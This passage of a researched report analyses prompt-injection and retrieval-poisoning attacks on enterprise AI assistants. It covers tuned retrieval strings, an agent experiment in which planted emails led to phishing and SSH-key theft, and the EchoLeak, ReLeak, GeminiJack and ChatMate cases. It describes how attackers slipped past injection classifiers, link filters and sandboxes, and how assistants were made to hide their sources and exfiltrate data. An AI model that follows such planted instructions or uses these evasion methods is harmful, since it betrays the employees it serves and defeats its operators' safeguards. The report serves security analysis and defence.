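This cost about $0.21 per question on OpenAI's embedding model. The strings don't have to make sense as prose, but their individual tokens can look harmless. In the finance collection, the most common of these tokens was "business".

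On seven of the 11 collections, strings of five to ten tokens got the planted text into the top five nearly every time. The web search collection MS MARCO and the debate collection were harder, but about 15 tokens brought the rate above 80% on both. Collection size made no visible difference. The attack's success depended on the score of the fifth-best genuine document, which corresponds to the 0.80 in the Harlow example. That score averaged about 0.64 on a nutrition collection where the attack never failed. On MS MARCO it averaged 0.75 where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed.

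On the finance collection, the attack worked almost perfectly against all eight embedding models tested, from small open ones to commercial services. An attacker who guesses the wrong embedding model does worse. Strings built on a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family got the text retrieved only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model, although strings built on OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the others. The attacker must also guess the question. Rewording it lowered the retrieval rate by less than ten percentage points on most collections, and tuning for several wordings at once made up the loss.

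For the agent experiment, the researchers used real emails from the archive of the energy company Enron. They chose one employee's mailbox, had Claude Sonnet 4 write ten questions its owner might often ask, and planted one malicious email per question. An agent running on GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o-mini could search the mailbox, send email, look up contacts and run Python programs. In a second setup, a coordinating agent divided the work among several others. The figures below are for the strongest version of the attack, which put both the tuned string and a copy of the question before the instruction.

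| What the planted email made the agent do | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed answer chosen by the attacker | 16% | 4% |
| Send an email containing a phishing link | 84% | 74% |
| Copy the planted instructions into an outgoing email | 18% | 64% |
| Send a phishing link to every contact | 98% | 84% |
| Run the attacker's program, with a single agent | 2% | 22% |
| Run the attacker's program, with a team of agents | 80% | 36% |

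The attacker's program copied the user's SSH keys, files that let their holder log in to servers. GPT-4o almost never ran the program alone but ran it in 80% of runs as part of a team. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code saw only a teammate's request, not the malicious email. An employee might similarly trust a file because a colleague saved it.

The retrieval results probably apply more widely than the agent results. Each agent figure comes from ten questions from one mailbox, repeated five times, and GPT-4o is several generations old. The researchers tested only embedding-based search. They did not try hybrid search, which also matches exact words, or reranking, in which a second model reorders the results, and they acknowledge that either might weaken the attack.

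### Planted instructions and planted falsehoods

Chang and colleagues found that untuned text was never retrieved, whereas Zou and colleagues got their planted passages retrieved easily. This is probably because Chang's team planted a general command and Zou's team planted false statements about the subject of the question. A question about travel expenses has much more in common with a false statement about travel expenses than with a general command. When Zou and colleagues left out the copied question, the search still retrieved 48% of their false passages on one question set, 99% on another and 36% on the third. A false statement about the right subject can therefore be retrieved without tuning, even if it is an honest mistake.

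The two kinds of text do different harm once retrieved. A planted instruction can redirect the system, so that an agent sends email or runs a program nobody asked for. The attack fails if the model recognises the instruction and doesn't follow it. Developers often tell the model not to follow instructions in retrieved text, but this is unreliable. Guo and Wei gave older open models that rule and planted hidden instructions in 6,200 web pages, and the models still followed the planted instructions 24.9% of the time on average.

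A planted falsehood works if the model treats it as true, as a RAG system normally does with retrieved text. It cannot by itself make an agent run a program, though an agent that pays invoices might act on a false bank account number. *ToxicRAG* (2026) and *DenialRAG* (2026) both describe attacks that plant a single false document. *DenialRAG* lists company wikis, shared documentation and material imported from third parties as ways to plant one.

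How often models adopt a falsehood depends on what else they read. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models multiple-choice questions that the models could already answer correctly, along with a short false text that contained no instructions. The models switched to the wrong answer in 75.4% of cases when they saw only the false text, and in 21.0% when they also saw a correct one. With both texts, the rate was 38.1% when the false one came first and 3.9% when the correct one did. An assistant that lists passages by score would put a planted text first if it was written to score highest.

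These models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and any step-by-step reasoning was switched off, so the newest assistants may do better. Korn's 81.9% came from a stronger model, but Korn's planted text also discredited the correct sources.

Filters such as Microsoft's Prompt Shields look for instructions, so they miss a planted falsehood. Zou and colleagues also tried flagging text with unusual wording, but GPT-4 had written the false passages in ordinary prose, so they looked like the rest of the database. Either kind of filter could stop Eve's demand that Copilot ignore other documents. Korn's remark is harder to classify, because employees have legitimate reasons to write that an earlier price list is out of date. A filter that removed every such sentence would also remove the information an assistant needs to choose the right version.

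### How far the test collections resemble a company's files

Most of these experiments used Wikipedia or web pages, which contain little of the clutter in a company's files. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) more closely resembles a company's files, with about 500,000 synthetic documents from an imaginary software company. It includes 275,000 Slack messages and 120,000 emails but only 5,000 wiki pages. The researchers misfiled some documents on purpose and made near-copies of others with a few facts changed.

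Sun and colleagues also measured how crowded such a store is. On average, a document's similarity to its ten nearest neighbours was 0.83, the same as in files from Onyx, the company where most of the researchers work, and higher than the 0.69 in a collection of web pages. By the reasoning of Chang and colleagues, a crowded store should be harder to attack, because a planted text has more close competitors. This is only an inference, since Sun and colleagues planted no hostile documents.

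An assistant that handles outdated documents badly will probably handle planted ones badly too. Wang and colleagues also gave their models true statements about the wrong year, place or person. These led to wrong answers in 29.3% of cases when given alone, but in only 0.9% when the correct text was included. A superseded policy therefore does the most harm when the search misses the current one. In *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a test of 983 office-style tasks, models recognised conflicts between retrieved documents less than 45% of the time. *LayerRAG-Bench* (2026) pairs each of 80 company policies with a superseded version and also covers permission filtering, but deliberately leaves out attacks.

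Company search systems also have more stages than the ones in most attack experiments. According to *RAGSmith* (2025), they often combine hybrid search with heavy reranking, partly because embedding models know little about a company's acronyms and code names. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how older attacks fare against chunking and reranking. At the smallest chunk size, the best chunk of a typical document built with the method of Zou and colleagues scored only 32% as high as the whole document. A text needed 70% to survive reranking reliably.

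Nie and colleagues then wrote planted texts in which each part makes sense alone and answers the question. These kept 81% of their score at the same chunk size. Splitting files into chunks can even help an attacker who writes a long text. In EchoLeak, Copilot split one long email into many chunks, each of which had a chance of matching a question. Nie's attackers had an advantage in the main test, though, because they could tune their texts on open models of the same type as the target's.

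*RAGSmith* also mentions filters that favour recent documents and filters that drop files the user isn't allowed to open. Favouring recent documents may help an attacker, since a newly planted file is among the most recent in the store. Permission filters limit the damage when a planted file sits in a folder that few people can read. They don't protect against Harlow's note, because the clerk saved it where the whole purchasing team could find it.

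## Emails that Microsoft 365 Copilot reads: EchoLeak and ReLeak

EchoLeak and ReLeak are two sets of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a stranger steal a company's data by sending an employee an email. The employee did not have to open the email, only to use Copilot as usual. Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found EchoLeak in January 2025 and published it on June 11, after Microsoft had fixed it. Cato Networks, another security company, bought Aim that September, and the same team published ReLeak on December 3, 2026. Both companies sell products that protect AI systems, and neither knows of anyone using the flaws against a real victim.

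In the SharePoint test by RoyChowdhury and colleagues, Eve was an employee who could share files with her coworkers. An outsider needs only an employee's email address to get text into Copilot's search.

### The mailbox as part of the searchable pool

Copilot looks for material through Microsoft Graph, the service that gives programs access to a company's Microsoft 365 data. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, says it covers the employee's mailbox and OneDrive, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Anyone can send email to that mailbox, so Copilot can read text from outsiders, although it seems to work only on internal material because only employees can use it.

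Suppose a stranger emails an employee and she never opens the message. If she later asks Copilot about parental leave, it searches that email as well as the HR documents, and a matching passage from the email can reach the model alongside the official policy.

Bargury (2024), of the security company Zenity, had warned about this at the Black Hat conference the year before. He wrote in his slides that Copilot "doesn't distinguish external from internal" messages, and showed a real colleague next to an impostor with the same name. By his account, an attacker needs a way in, which email provides; instructions that take control of the model; and a way to get something out.

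### "LLM scope violation"

Aim Labs coined the term "LLM scope violation" for what the attacker's email does once the model has received it. Ravia, who heads the team, defines it as instructions from an untrusted source making a language model use trusted data in its input without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, the untrusted source was the attacker's email, and the trusted data was everything else the model had received, such as internal documents and earlier parts of the conversation.

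The idea rests on the principle of least privilege, the security engineering rule that a program should have only the access its job requires. A stranger has no right to read the company's files, so in Ravia's view a stranger's text should not be able to direct a model to them. He compares the email to a program with few rights that gets a more powerful program to open files on its behalf. Hardy's compiler at Tymshare could be misused in the same way.

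Ravia accepts that EchoLeak is a case of indirect prompt injection, but argues that engineers need the narrower name "scope violation" to build defences. His example is the buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Once engineers had a name for overflows on the stack, one area of memory, they could build a specific protection for it. Similarly, a filter against scope violations could check whether an email refers to information outside itself, instead of trying to judge whether it sounds hostile.

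Legitimate emails can also direct the model to internal data, however. A customer who asks for an order's delivery date wants the company to look it up in its own records and send the answer. An employee who has Copilot draft the reply wants the model to act on that request. The employee's consent separates this from an attack, and a filter cannot detect that consent by examining only the email.

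### How an image address leaks data

The image-link route that Microsoft describes works because a picture's address can carry extra information after the file name. Websites use this for harmless purposes, such as requesting a smaller version. The server receives the whole address and normally logs it.

Suppose a company is about to bid 4.2 million euros for a contract, and an attacker gets Copilot to end an answer with a picture whose address contains the bid. The attacker's server then receives a request like this:

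```
GET /picture.png?note=bid-4.2-million
```

The attack works even if the server has no picture to send back. The employee sees at most a broken image, and by then the figure is in the attacker's log. Browsers load pictures automatically, whereas an ordinary link with the same address would leak nothing until somebody clicked it.

This method is older than EchoLeak. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post on the security researcher's blog Embrace The Red, traces it back to Bing Chat, an earlier Microsoft chatbot. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, described EchoLeak as an extended form of an attack already seen in a dozen products, in which the model puts private data into a link. Willison calls the conditions for this attack the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out.

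### EchoLeak step by step

Microsoft had already built defenses against this kind of attack. A classifier screened retrieved text for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers, and the Copilot web page could load images only from approved domains. Aim's researchers spent about three months figuring out how Copilot worked, according to Fortune (2025), and found a way past each defense.

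**Getting into the search results.** Chang and colleagues later showed that a search rarely returns an instruction unrelated to the question. Aim's researchers dealt with this by writing one very long email that covered many subjects. They expected Copilot to split it into chunks, and repeated the instructions under a series of headings on things employees ask about, such as onboarding and leave of absence.

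The researchers had considered a subtler method, which was to make small spelling changes, such as a 5 for an s. These leave a sentence clear to a language model but move its embedding. In a test on one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, below the similarity between the phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". An attacker could use such copies to spread one instruction across many subjects. But the researchers did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so they could not work out which changes would help. The headings were enough to make Copilot retrieve the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no success rate.

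To get past the classifier, the researchers addressed the instructions to the employee and never mentioned AI, assistants or Copilot. The email read like one person asking another to do something, as much office email does, and the classifier let it through. The language model then carried out the request. Ravia thinks a much better classifier would be hard to train, because good collections of real injection attempts are scarce and an attempt can be on any subject and in any tone or language.

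**Keeping the link in the answer.** Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation that the chat window turns into formatted text. A Markdown link can have its address directly after the link's text, or a short label there and the address further down. Copilot's filter removed addresses in the first form but missed those in the second. This gap gave the researchers a working attack, although the employee still had to click the link.

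Markdown uses almost the same notation for images as for links, and the filter had the same gap there. The researchers made Copilot produce an image so that the browser would request its address without the user clicking anything. The attacker's server was not on the list of approved domains, however, so the request was still blocked.

Such a list is called a content security policy, and browsers enforce it for the website that sets it. Copilot's policy allowed pictures from a few dozen addresses, most of them Microsoft's own, so the researchers looked for a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address for anyone who asked. SharePoint had one, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. Teams had another that needed no invitation. The browser sent the picture request to Teams, which passed it on to the attacker's server with the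 company's data still in the address.

**Hiding the source.** Copilot normally cites the documents it uses for an answer. The email contained a request not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out. Eve had made Copilot drop the link to her report with a similar excuse about privacy.

The approved list failed in much the same way that trusting documents because of where they are stored fails. Microsoft's engineers treated a request to Teams as safe because Microsoft runs Teams, but the address inside the request came from a stranger.

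### What EchoLeak exposed and how Microsoft fixed it

The attack could leak anything in the model's input, including the chat history, whatever Copilot had retrieved for the question, and details such as the names of the user and the company. The attacker could tell the model to pick the most sensitive item but could not choose the employee's question, so a question about parental leave might have exposed very little.

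EchoLeak's public identifier is CVE-2025-32711, and The Next Web reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 on the standard CVSS scale. According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), Aim reported the flaw in January, and Microsoft began repairing it in the spring and installed the fix on its own servers in May. Microsoft said that customers did not need to do anything and that it had no evidence of attackers using the flaw.

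Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now removes embedded images and links with labelled addresses from content that comes from outside the company. They also mention reports of new options that stop Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts. Stopping Copilot from reading any outside email would keep attackers from reaching it this way, but a sales team that works mostly from customers' emails would lose much of what it uses Copilot for.

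Ravia, of Aim, calls EchoLeak the first practical attack on an LLM application that adversaries could use as a weapon, which is hard to reconcile with the dozen earlier products that Willison mentions. Aim's narrower claim is more convincing. It is that EchoLeak avoided the restrictions of earlier attacks, in which either the user had to point the chatbot at the malicious text or the attacker could get only very limited kinds of data.

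### ReLeak's three exits

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three new zero-click ways of getting data out of Copilot. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Cato team found them with AI agents that wrote malicious prompts and tested them on Copilot. Each attack began with an email, as EchoLeak did, and Microsoft's injection classifiers failed to stop it. When Copilot processed the email as part of an ordinary request, it followed the email's instructions, searched for confidential information that the employee could open, and sent it out.

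| Exit | Identifier | Date of Microsoft's patch |
|---|---|---|
| Image fetched through Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | November 15, 2026 |
| Generated file with a link inside | CVE-2026-124132 | November 11, 2026 |
| Program in the code sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | September 17, 2026 |

The Bing route was similar to EchoLeak. Copilot put the stolen data into the address of an image, the employee's browser loaded the image through Bing, and Bing passed the data to the attacker's server.

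In the file route, Copilot created a document with the data in a link and saved it to OneDrive or SharePoint, where one of Microsoft's background services followed the link. The researchers made this work with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* points out that the data could leave even after the chat had ended. Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты* gives a delay of one to eight minutes in Cato's tests, with nobody opening the file. The content security policy did not apply to this route because it restricts only what a browser loads.

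In the third attack, Copilot wrote and ran a program. Copilot can run Python code inside a sandbox, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet. According to Microsoft's documentation, as reported by Punto Informatico, the sandbox blocks outgoing traffic. The researchers found ways around the block, and the program sent the data straight to an outside server. Microsoft gave this flaw a severity score of 8.6.

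Each of the three routes worked on its own, so closing one would have left an attacker with the other two. Cato did not demonstrate all three in a single attack.

Cato reported the flaws between July 29 and August 20, 2026, so Microsoft took four to seven weeks to patch the sandbox and roughly three to three and a half months to patch the other two. EchoLeak had taken about four months to patch.

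### The same request as a business requirement

According to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, Copilot refused a direct order in an email to hand over data but followed the same request when Cato's researchers framed it as a business requirement.

Some of Microsoft's protection evidently works, since an attacker who simply orders Copilot to send out secrets fails. But the protection seems to depend more on how a request is worded than on what would happen if Copilot carried it out, because both versions of the request would have sent the same data to the same place.

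Business requirements are also a natural disguise for malicious instructions, because office documents are full of them. Invoices must show an order number, reports must follow a template, and replies to a certain client must include a project code. People write these rules without saying who will apply them, and an employee who uses Copilot to prepare an invoice wants it to follow the rule about order numbers. A model that ignored every requirement it found in a document would do the job badly.

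Aim had used the same weakness in 2025, when it addressed its instructions to the employee and gave compliance as the reason for hiding the email. ReLeak showed that the weakness remained more than a year later, although Copilot had changed considerably. Ravia says the 2025 Copilot ran on GPT-4. By July 2026 Microsoft had moved the Copilot in Word to GPT-5.5, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026). Newer models are probably better at recognising an attack, but Cato's result suggests that this helps less when the text closely resembles ordinary work.

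### What changed and what stayed the same

| | EchoLeak | ReLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | An email from a stranger | An email from a stranger |
| Disguise | A request to the employee | A business requirement |
| Data within reach | What the model had already received | What Copilot could find with the employee's permissions |
| Way out | An image, through Teams | An image through Bing, a generated file, or a program |

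ReLeak was worse than EchoLeak in one important respect, because the attacker's email could make Copilot run searches. An EchoLeak attacker could get only what the employee's question and earlier chat had brought into the model's input. In ReLeak, the company's other files were at risk even when the employee asked a harmless question.

Cato's researchers note that attackers also gained more ways to get data out as Copilot gained abilities. Reddy and Gujral observe that the EchoLeak attacker needed a link because Copilot could not send emails on its own in early 2025. By 2026 Copilot could create files and run code, and each of these abilities gave attackers another way to extract data.

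The policy that Ravia printed in 2025 already listed Bing as an approved source for images, next to the Teams and SharePoint domains that Aim used. In June 2026 the security company Varonis published a separate attack on Copilot, which *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes. The victim had to click a link, which made Copilot search for data and put it into an image address. Bing's image search then fetched that address from the attacker's server. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw. Within about two months of Varonis's publication, Cato had reported another route through Bing.

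Microsoft could remove Bing from the list, but other services on it might also fetch outside addresses, and checking a few dozen domains for every such function is slow. Aim needed some tedious digging, in Ravia's words, to find the function in SharePoint. The list also cannot stop data from leaving by routes that bypass the browser.

In both cases, the patches closed routes by which data could leave, but a stranger's email can still enter the material that Copilot searches. Microsoft has concentrated on stopping data from leaving, rather than on the other two parts of Willison's trifecta, for good reasons. Companies buy Copilot to read private data and outside email together, so removing either would defeat the purpose, whereas few employees would miss a picture from an unknown server. A route out is also a specific fault that an engineer can fix and test, while telling an attacker's requirement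 from a client's is a much vaguer problem.

### Microsoft's reply and the researchers' interests

According to The Hacker News, Microsoft says its classifiers help block high-risk prompts but may not be available in every Copilot scenario. Customers with Defender for Office 365 also get a check on email as it arrives. Infosecurity Magazine's article on ReLeak contains no comment from Microsoft. When the article appeared, the public CVE records gave details only of the sandbox flaw, and the other two flaws still had only reserved numbers.

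Cato's researchers complained that Microsoft had made "too little progress" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security for AI agents, and Ravia's report on EchoLeak ends by recommending a real-time guardrail that Aim had developed against scope violations. Neither company has an incentive to play down the danger or to suggest that customers could do without such products.

Microsoft assigned the flaws identifiers and patched them, so their existence is not in doubt. It is less certain how reliably the attacks worked. Reddy and Gujral work at a university and have no product to sell, but they took their account of EchoLeak from Aim and did not repeat the attack.

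The lack of known victims is only partly reassuring. Reddy and Gujral note that a successful EchoLeak attack would have looked like a broken image to the employee, and Copilot's answer would not have mentioned the email. The company's network records would have shown a browser contacting Teams, which is routine in an office that uses Microsoft 365. Microsoft could look for signs of an attack much more easily, because its own service sent the last request, which went to the attacker's server.

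## Files shared by outsiders: GeminiJack and ChatMate

Outsiders can also reach an AI assistant through files, and two research teams have shown this with products that large companies use. The AI security company Noma Security published GeminiJack in December 2025. In that attack, an employee's search for budgets brought up an outsider's document, and Google's Gemini Enterprise followed the instructions hidden in it. Rubrik Zero Labs, the research team of the data security company Rubrik, published ChatMate in August 2026. In that attack, an employee gave Microsoft 365 Copilot a form from an outside company, and the sender could then ask Copilot questions and read the answers. Google and Microsoft have since fixed the flaws.

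### Sharing a file into someone's Drive

In Google Drive, the owner of a document can share it by entering another person's email address. The document stays in the owner's account but also appears in the other person's "Shared with me" list and Drive searches. Unless the company has restricted this, a stranger can share a document with any employee whose address they know, and the employee does not have to accept it first. The owner can also switch off the email that notifies the recipient. Noma noted that an attacker could share a planted document without any notification, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*.

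The owner of a shared Google document can also rewrite it at any time, whereas an email attachment stays as it was when it was sent. A purchasing clerk might open a supplier's shared price list in March and find nothing wrong with it, but by June an assistant could be reading very different text under the same name.

Google's *Manage external sharing for your organization* explains that administrators can leave external sharing on, turn it off, or restrict it to an allowlist of trusted domains. These settings mainly control what employees send out. A company that turns external sharing off must separately choose to block incoming files, and a company that uses an allowlist can still let employees receive files from domains not on the list. The guide identifies data leaks as the risk, so an administrator focused on that risk could stop company files from getting out and still let in a document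 from anyone. Blocking incoming files is also awkward for a company whose clients and auditors work in Google Docs.

By default, Drive shows an "External" indicator on a file if someone outside the company owns it or has access to it. The indicator therefore covers both confidentiality (who can read the file) and integrity (who could have written it). A budget that the finance director wrote and shared with the company's auditor gets the same indicator as a document that a stranger wrote.

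Drive also does not show the indicator if a Google Groups mailing group that the company owns can open the file, even when the group has outside members. Google probably intended this exception for the company's own files, but read literally, it would also remove the indicator from a document that a stranger had shared with a sales team's group address.

Outsiders can also become members of a shared drive, a folder that belongs to a team instead of one person. A contractor with the right access level can add documents there, and the company then owns them. The indicator shows that the drive has an outside member. If the team removes the contractor when the project ends, the indicator presumably disappears, but the contractor's documents stay.

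### Guests in SharePoint

Microsoft gives administrators four settings for sharing SharePoint files outside the company.

| Setting | Outsiders who can open a shared file |
|---|---|
| Anyone | Whoever has the link, without signing in |
| New and existing guests | People who sign in or enter a verification code |
| Existing guests | People already listed as guests in the company's directory |
| Only people in your organization | Nobody |

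A single site can have a stricter setting than the company as a whole, but not a looser one.

A guest is an outsider with an entry in the company's user directory. If the owner of a SharePoint team site lets a guest edit, the guest can upload documents to the same library as the team's own files. SharePoint records the guest's name as the person who last changed the file, but a colleague who doesn't recognise the name may not realise that it belongs to an outsider. Employees can also send a file request, a link that lets people upload to a folder without seeing what else is in it.

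An outsider usually needs an employee's help to get a file into a company's SharePoint. A file that a supplier shares from its own SharePoint normally stays on the supplier's site. In Google Drive, a stranger can put a document among an employee's files without any help.

### GeminiJack: connected once, searched every time

Gemini Enterprise, Google's platform of AI assistants for companies, uses RAG to answer employees' questions from the company's own data. An administrator first chooses which sources it can search, such as Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. The system then has standing access to those sources for every question, as Noma's researchers explain in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. The administrator approves each source as a whole, so connecting an employee's documents also brings in the ones that outsiders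 have shared with that employee.

Paganini (2025), in *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*, reproduces Noma's description of the attack. The attacker writes an ordinary-looking document about budgets, hides instructions in it, and shares it with someone at the company. Later, an employee asks Gemini Enterprise for the fourth-quarter budget plans, and the search retrieves the attacker's document along with the genuine plans because it is also about budgets.

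Gemini then treats the hidden instructions as part of the request. It searches the connected sources for terms the attacker chose, such as "acquisition", and puts what it finds into the address of an image on the attacker's server. The employee gets the budget figures, and the browser sends that data to the attacker when it loads the image, as in EchoLeak. The attack also worked with an email or a calendar invitation instead of a document.

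GeminiJack went further than EchoLeak in one way, because Noma's document made Gemini run new searches. The emails in ReLeak later made Copilot do the same.

The accounts differ on whose question could trigger the attack. SecurityWeek quotes Noma as saying any employee's could, while SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* describes a search by the person who received the planted item. SC Media's version is more likely if Gemini Enterprise checked Drive's permissions before using a document, as such assistants normally do. Even then, the attack could reach more people if the attacker shared the document widely or an employee copied it to a team folder.

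### How much GeminiJack could take

Paganini writes that a single injection could have taken years of email, a complete calendar and entire document repositories. Noma's tests support a smaller claim. Sasi Levi, who leads Noma's security research, said in TechNadu's *New AI-Native Threat* that the team had extracted lengthy emails but had not checked the maximum amount. The model has to write the stolen text into the image's address, so the length of its answer limits what one question can leak. Taking years of email would require a great many questions, which is possible over time because the document stays in place and can work again whenever someone asks about budgets.

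The attacker still had to guess the subject of a question and which terms to search for, but neither was hard in this case. Most companies have budgets, and SecurityWeek lists "confidential", "legal", "salary" and "API key" as possible search terms.

### When Google learned of it, and what it changed

Press accounts disagree about when Noma reported the flaw to Google. SecurityWeek says May 2025, TechNadu says May 6, and Infosecurity Magazine and SC Media say June. The difference probably comes from the date format, since Paganini's account of Noma's report gives the date as "05/06/25", which Americans read as May 6 and most other people read as June 5. Paganini and Infosecurity Magazine also say that Noma reported the flaw the day it found it.

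Google confirmed receipt in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and SC Media reports that Google and Noma had resolved the problem by November. The fix therefore took five or six months, somewhat longer than Microsoft took to fix EchoLeak. Noma published its report on December 8. Google told SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate.

Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search work with the systems that index and retrieve documents. Vertex AI Search, a Google Cloud product that companies use to build their own search tools, had the same weakness as Gemini Enterprise. Google separated the two products completely, and they no longer share RAG features or steps that depend on a language model.

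It is harder to tell how well the fix deals with the cause. According to Noma's report, it addressed the confusion between instructions and content. But Levi told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details, and that Noma did not know whether Google had cleaned the retrieved text, changed how it reads the text, or rebuilt the retrieval steps. Noma could test whether its own attack still worked, but that is weaker evidence than knowing what Google changed. Levi also told TechNadu that Google had not filtered the HTML in Gemini's output, so the image tag reached the browser intact. Filtering out image tags would have stopped Noma's version of the attack without fixing the confusion.

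In a case from January 2026, the security company Miggo showed that a stranger's calendar invitation could make Gemini summarise an employee's private meetings in a new calendar event (The Hacker News, *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites*, 2026). Under many companies' calendar settings, the stranger could open that event and read the summary, so the attack did not need an image. Google has fixed this flaw too.

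Google Cloud has since added a different kind of check to its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. According to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, Eugene Bagdasarian and Lillian Tsai designed the check, which compares each action an agent proposes with the user's request and with rules in plain language. A search for salaries would look out of place after a question about budgets, but an attacker who wanted only the budgets might get past the check because a second search for budget documents would fit the question.

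Noma recommends that companies review which sources they have connected, and give agents access only when they need it and for a limited time. Sources would then no longer be connected once and left available for every question. This would reduce the data that a planted document could expose, since a question about budgets rarely requires a search of the calendar. But employees use such an assistant largely because they don't know where something is, and it would lose much of that advantage if they had to choose the source first.

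### ChatMate: a form that opens a conversation

EchoLeak and GeminiJack each got data out in a single pass, using instructions the attacker had written in advance. Ori Lahav wanted the attacker to be able to ask follow-up questions, which *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) calls remote prompt execution. The attacker sends a prompt to the victim's signed-in assistant, reads the reply, and decides what to ask next, without the victim doing anything more.

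*Ori Lahav (Rubrik Zero Labs)*, a write-up of Lahav's talk at the Black Hat security conference, describes a scenario in which an employee named John has a long form to deal with at five o'clock on a Friday. The form came from a company with which he is about to sign a contract. He gives the Word file to Copilot. The file contains a normal form and instructions that John cannot see.

The hidden instructions made Copilot run a program in its code sandbox. Copilot refuses to run code that seems to explore its surroundings, but it ran the same code when the document gave a plausible reason. The program then took control of the sandbox and used a separate flaw in Microsoft's Azure cloud to reach its host server, which had the internet connection that the sandbox lacked.

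At this point Lahav could take whatever Copilot put into the sandbox, which by itself meant little more than the uploaded documents. The larger gain came from sending text in the other direction, because Copilot reads what its programs print. Each exchange went roughly like this:

1. The attacker types a question, which travels through the server to the program in the sandbox.
2. The program prints the question as its output.
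3. Copilot reads the output and, because the document told it to, treats it as the next instruction. It searches the email, calendar, files or chats that John can open.
4. Copilot passes its answer to the sandbox, and the program sends it to the attacker.

In the demonstration, the attacker asked what was on the victim's calendar, learned of a meeting about buying a company, and then asked about that company. The exchange could continue until Copilot reached its turn limit. John saw only the result of the visible task.

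The attack is more dangerous when the attacker can ask follow-up questions than when the instructions are fixed. Someone who plants a budget document has to guess which search terms will find something valuable. An attacker in John's session could start with his calendar and use what it contained to choose the next search.

Lahav calls ChatMate the first publicly documented case of remote prompt execution, but acknowledges that its underlying loop is closely related to that of an earlier attack, Reprompt. In Reprompt, which the security company Varonis published in January 2026, a server sent Copilot further instructions that depended on Copilot's earlier replies. Unlike ChatMate, Reprompt used Copilot's normal internet access, and Varonis did not show a person typing questions and reading complete answers.

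### Microsoft's response

Rubrik reported five flaws in four Microsoft products, including Copilot and several Azure services. Microsoft assigned the identifier CVE-2026-32193, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. The bounty was $48,000, according to Lahav's announcement, which is reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-47061* (2026). Microsoft released the patch in June, about two months before the talk, according to Callahan's *Remote Prompt Execution Is a New Vulnerability Class* (2026), which describes ChatMate as a proof of concept that attackers had not used.

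The patch fixed the flaw in Azure, an ordinary software fault that engineers could find and correct. It did not give Copilot a way to tell the instructions John wanted it to follow from the ones hidden beside them. Cato's team also reported another sandbox flaw, in ReLeak, after the June patch.

Some of Rubrik's descriptions make the attack sound simpler and broader than Lahav's account does. *Phantom Keystrokes* (Fiehler, 2026), a post on Rubrik's blog, calls it relatively easy to do. Lahav needed to combine several flaws and at one point gave up for a month, though a criminal who obtained the finished document would have had little to do but send it. Joe Hladik, who heads Rubrik Zero Labs, spoke of "basically free access" to a customer's SharePoint and OneDrive files in a segment that Rubrik sponsored (SiliconANGLE, *AI sandbox escape exposes gaps in enterprise assistant security*, 2026).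 In Lahav's account, the attacker worked through one employee's Copilot session, with only that employee's permissions and a limited number of turns.

### What the employee did and could see

| | GeminiJack | ChatMate |
|---|---|---|
| The outsider's part | Shared a document, or sent an email or invitation | Sent a form to fill in |
| The employee's part | Asked a routine question on the same subject | Uploaded the form and asked Copilot to deal with it |
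| Why the assistant could read the file | An administrator had connected the store | The employee had handed it over |
| Could the employee tell that an outsider wrote it? | Usually, by finding the file in Drive | Yes, from the start |

The employee in GeminiJack had little chance of noticing the attack. Drive would normally have marked the planted document "External", but that label appears beside the file in Drive, and the employee was reading an answer in Gemini Enterprise. Google now screens files and emails when employees use Gemini in Gmail, Drive and its document editors, and says that Gemini tells the user when it has left out suspicious content. Such a notice would at least let the employee know that one of the sources was bad.

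John knew the form came from the other company, but this made no difference because he had a contract to sign and a reason to trust them. At worst, he expected the form to waste his evening. An "External" label would have given him no new information. It could have helped only if Copilot had used it, for example by refusing to run programs or search John's email in response to an outsider's text.

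There was also more reason for Copilot to follow this document than for Gemini to follow the planted one. John had chosen the file himself and wanted Copilot to follow its visible instructions, such as which boxes to complete.

The two cases also call for different precautions. A company could have kept GeminiJack's document out by blocking files shared from outside, though the attacker could then have sent the same text by email. No sharing setting would have stopped ChatMate, because the form arrived by ordinary business email and John uploaded it himself.

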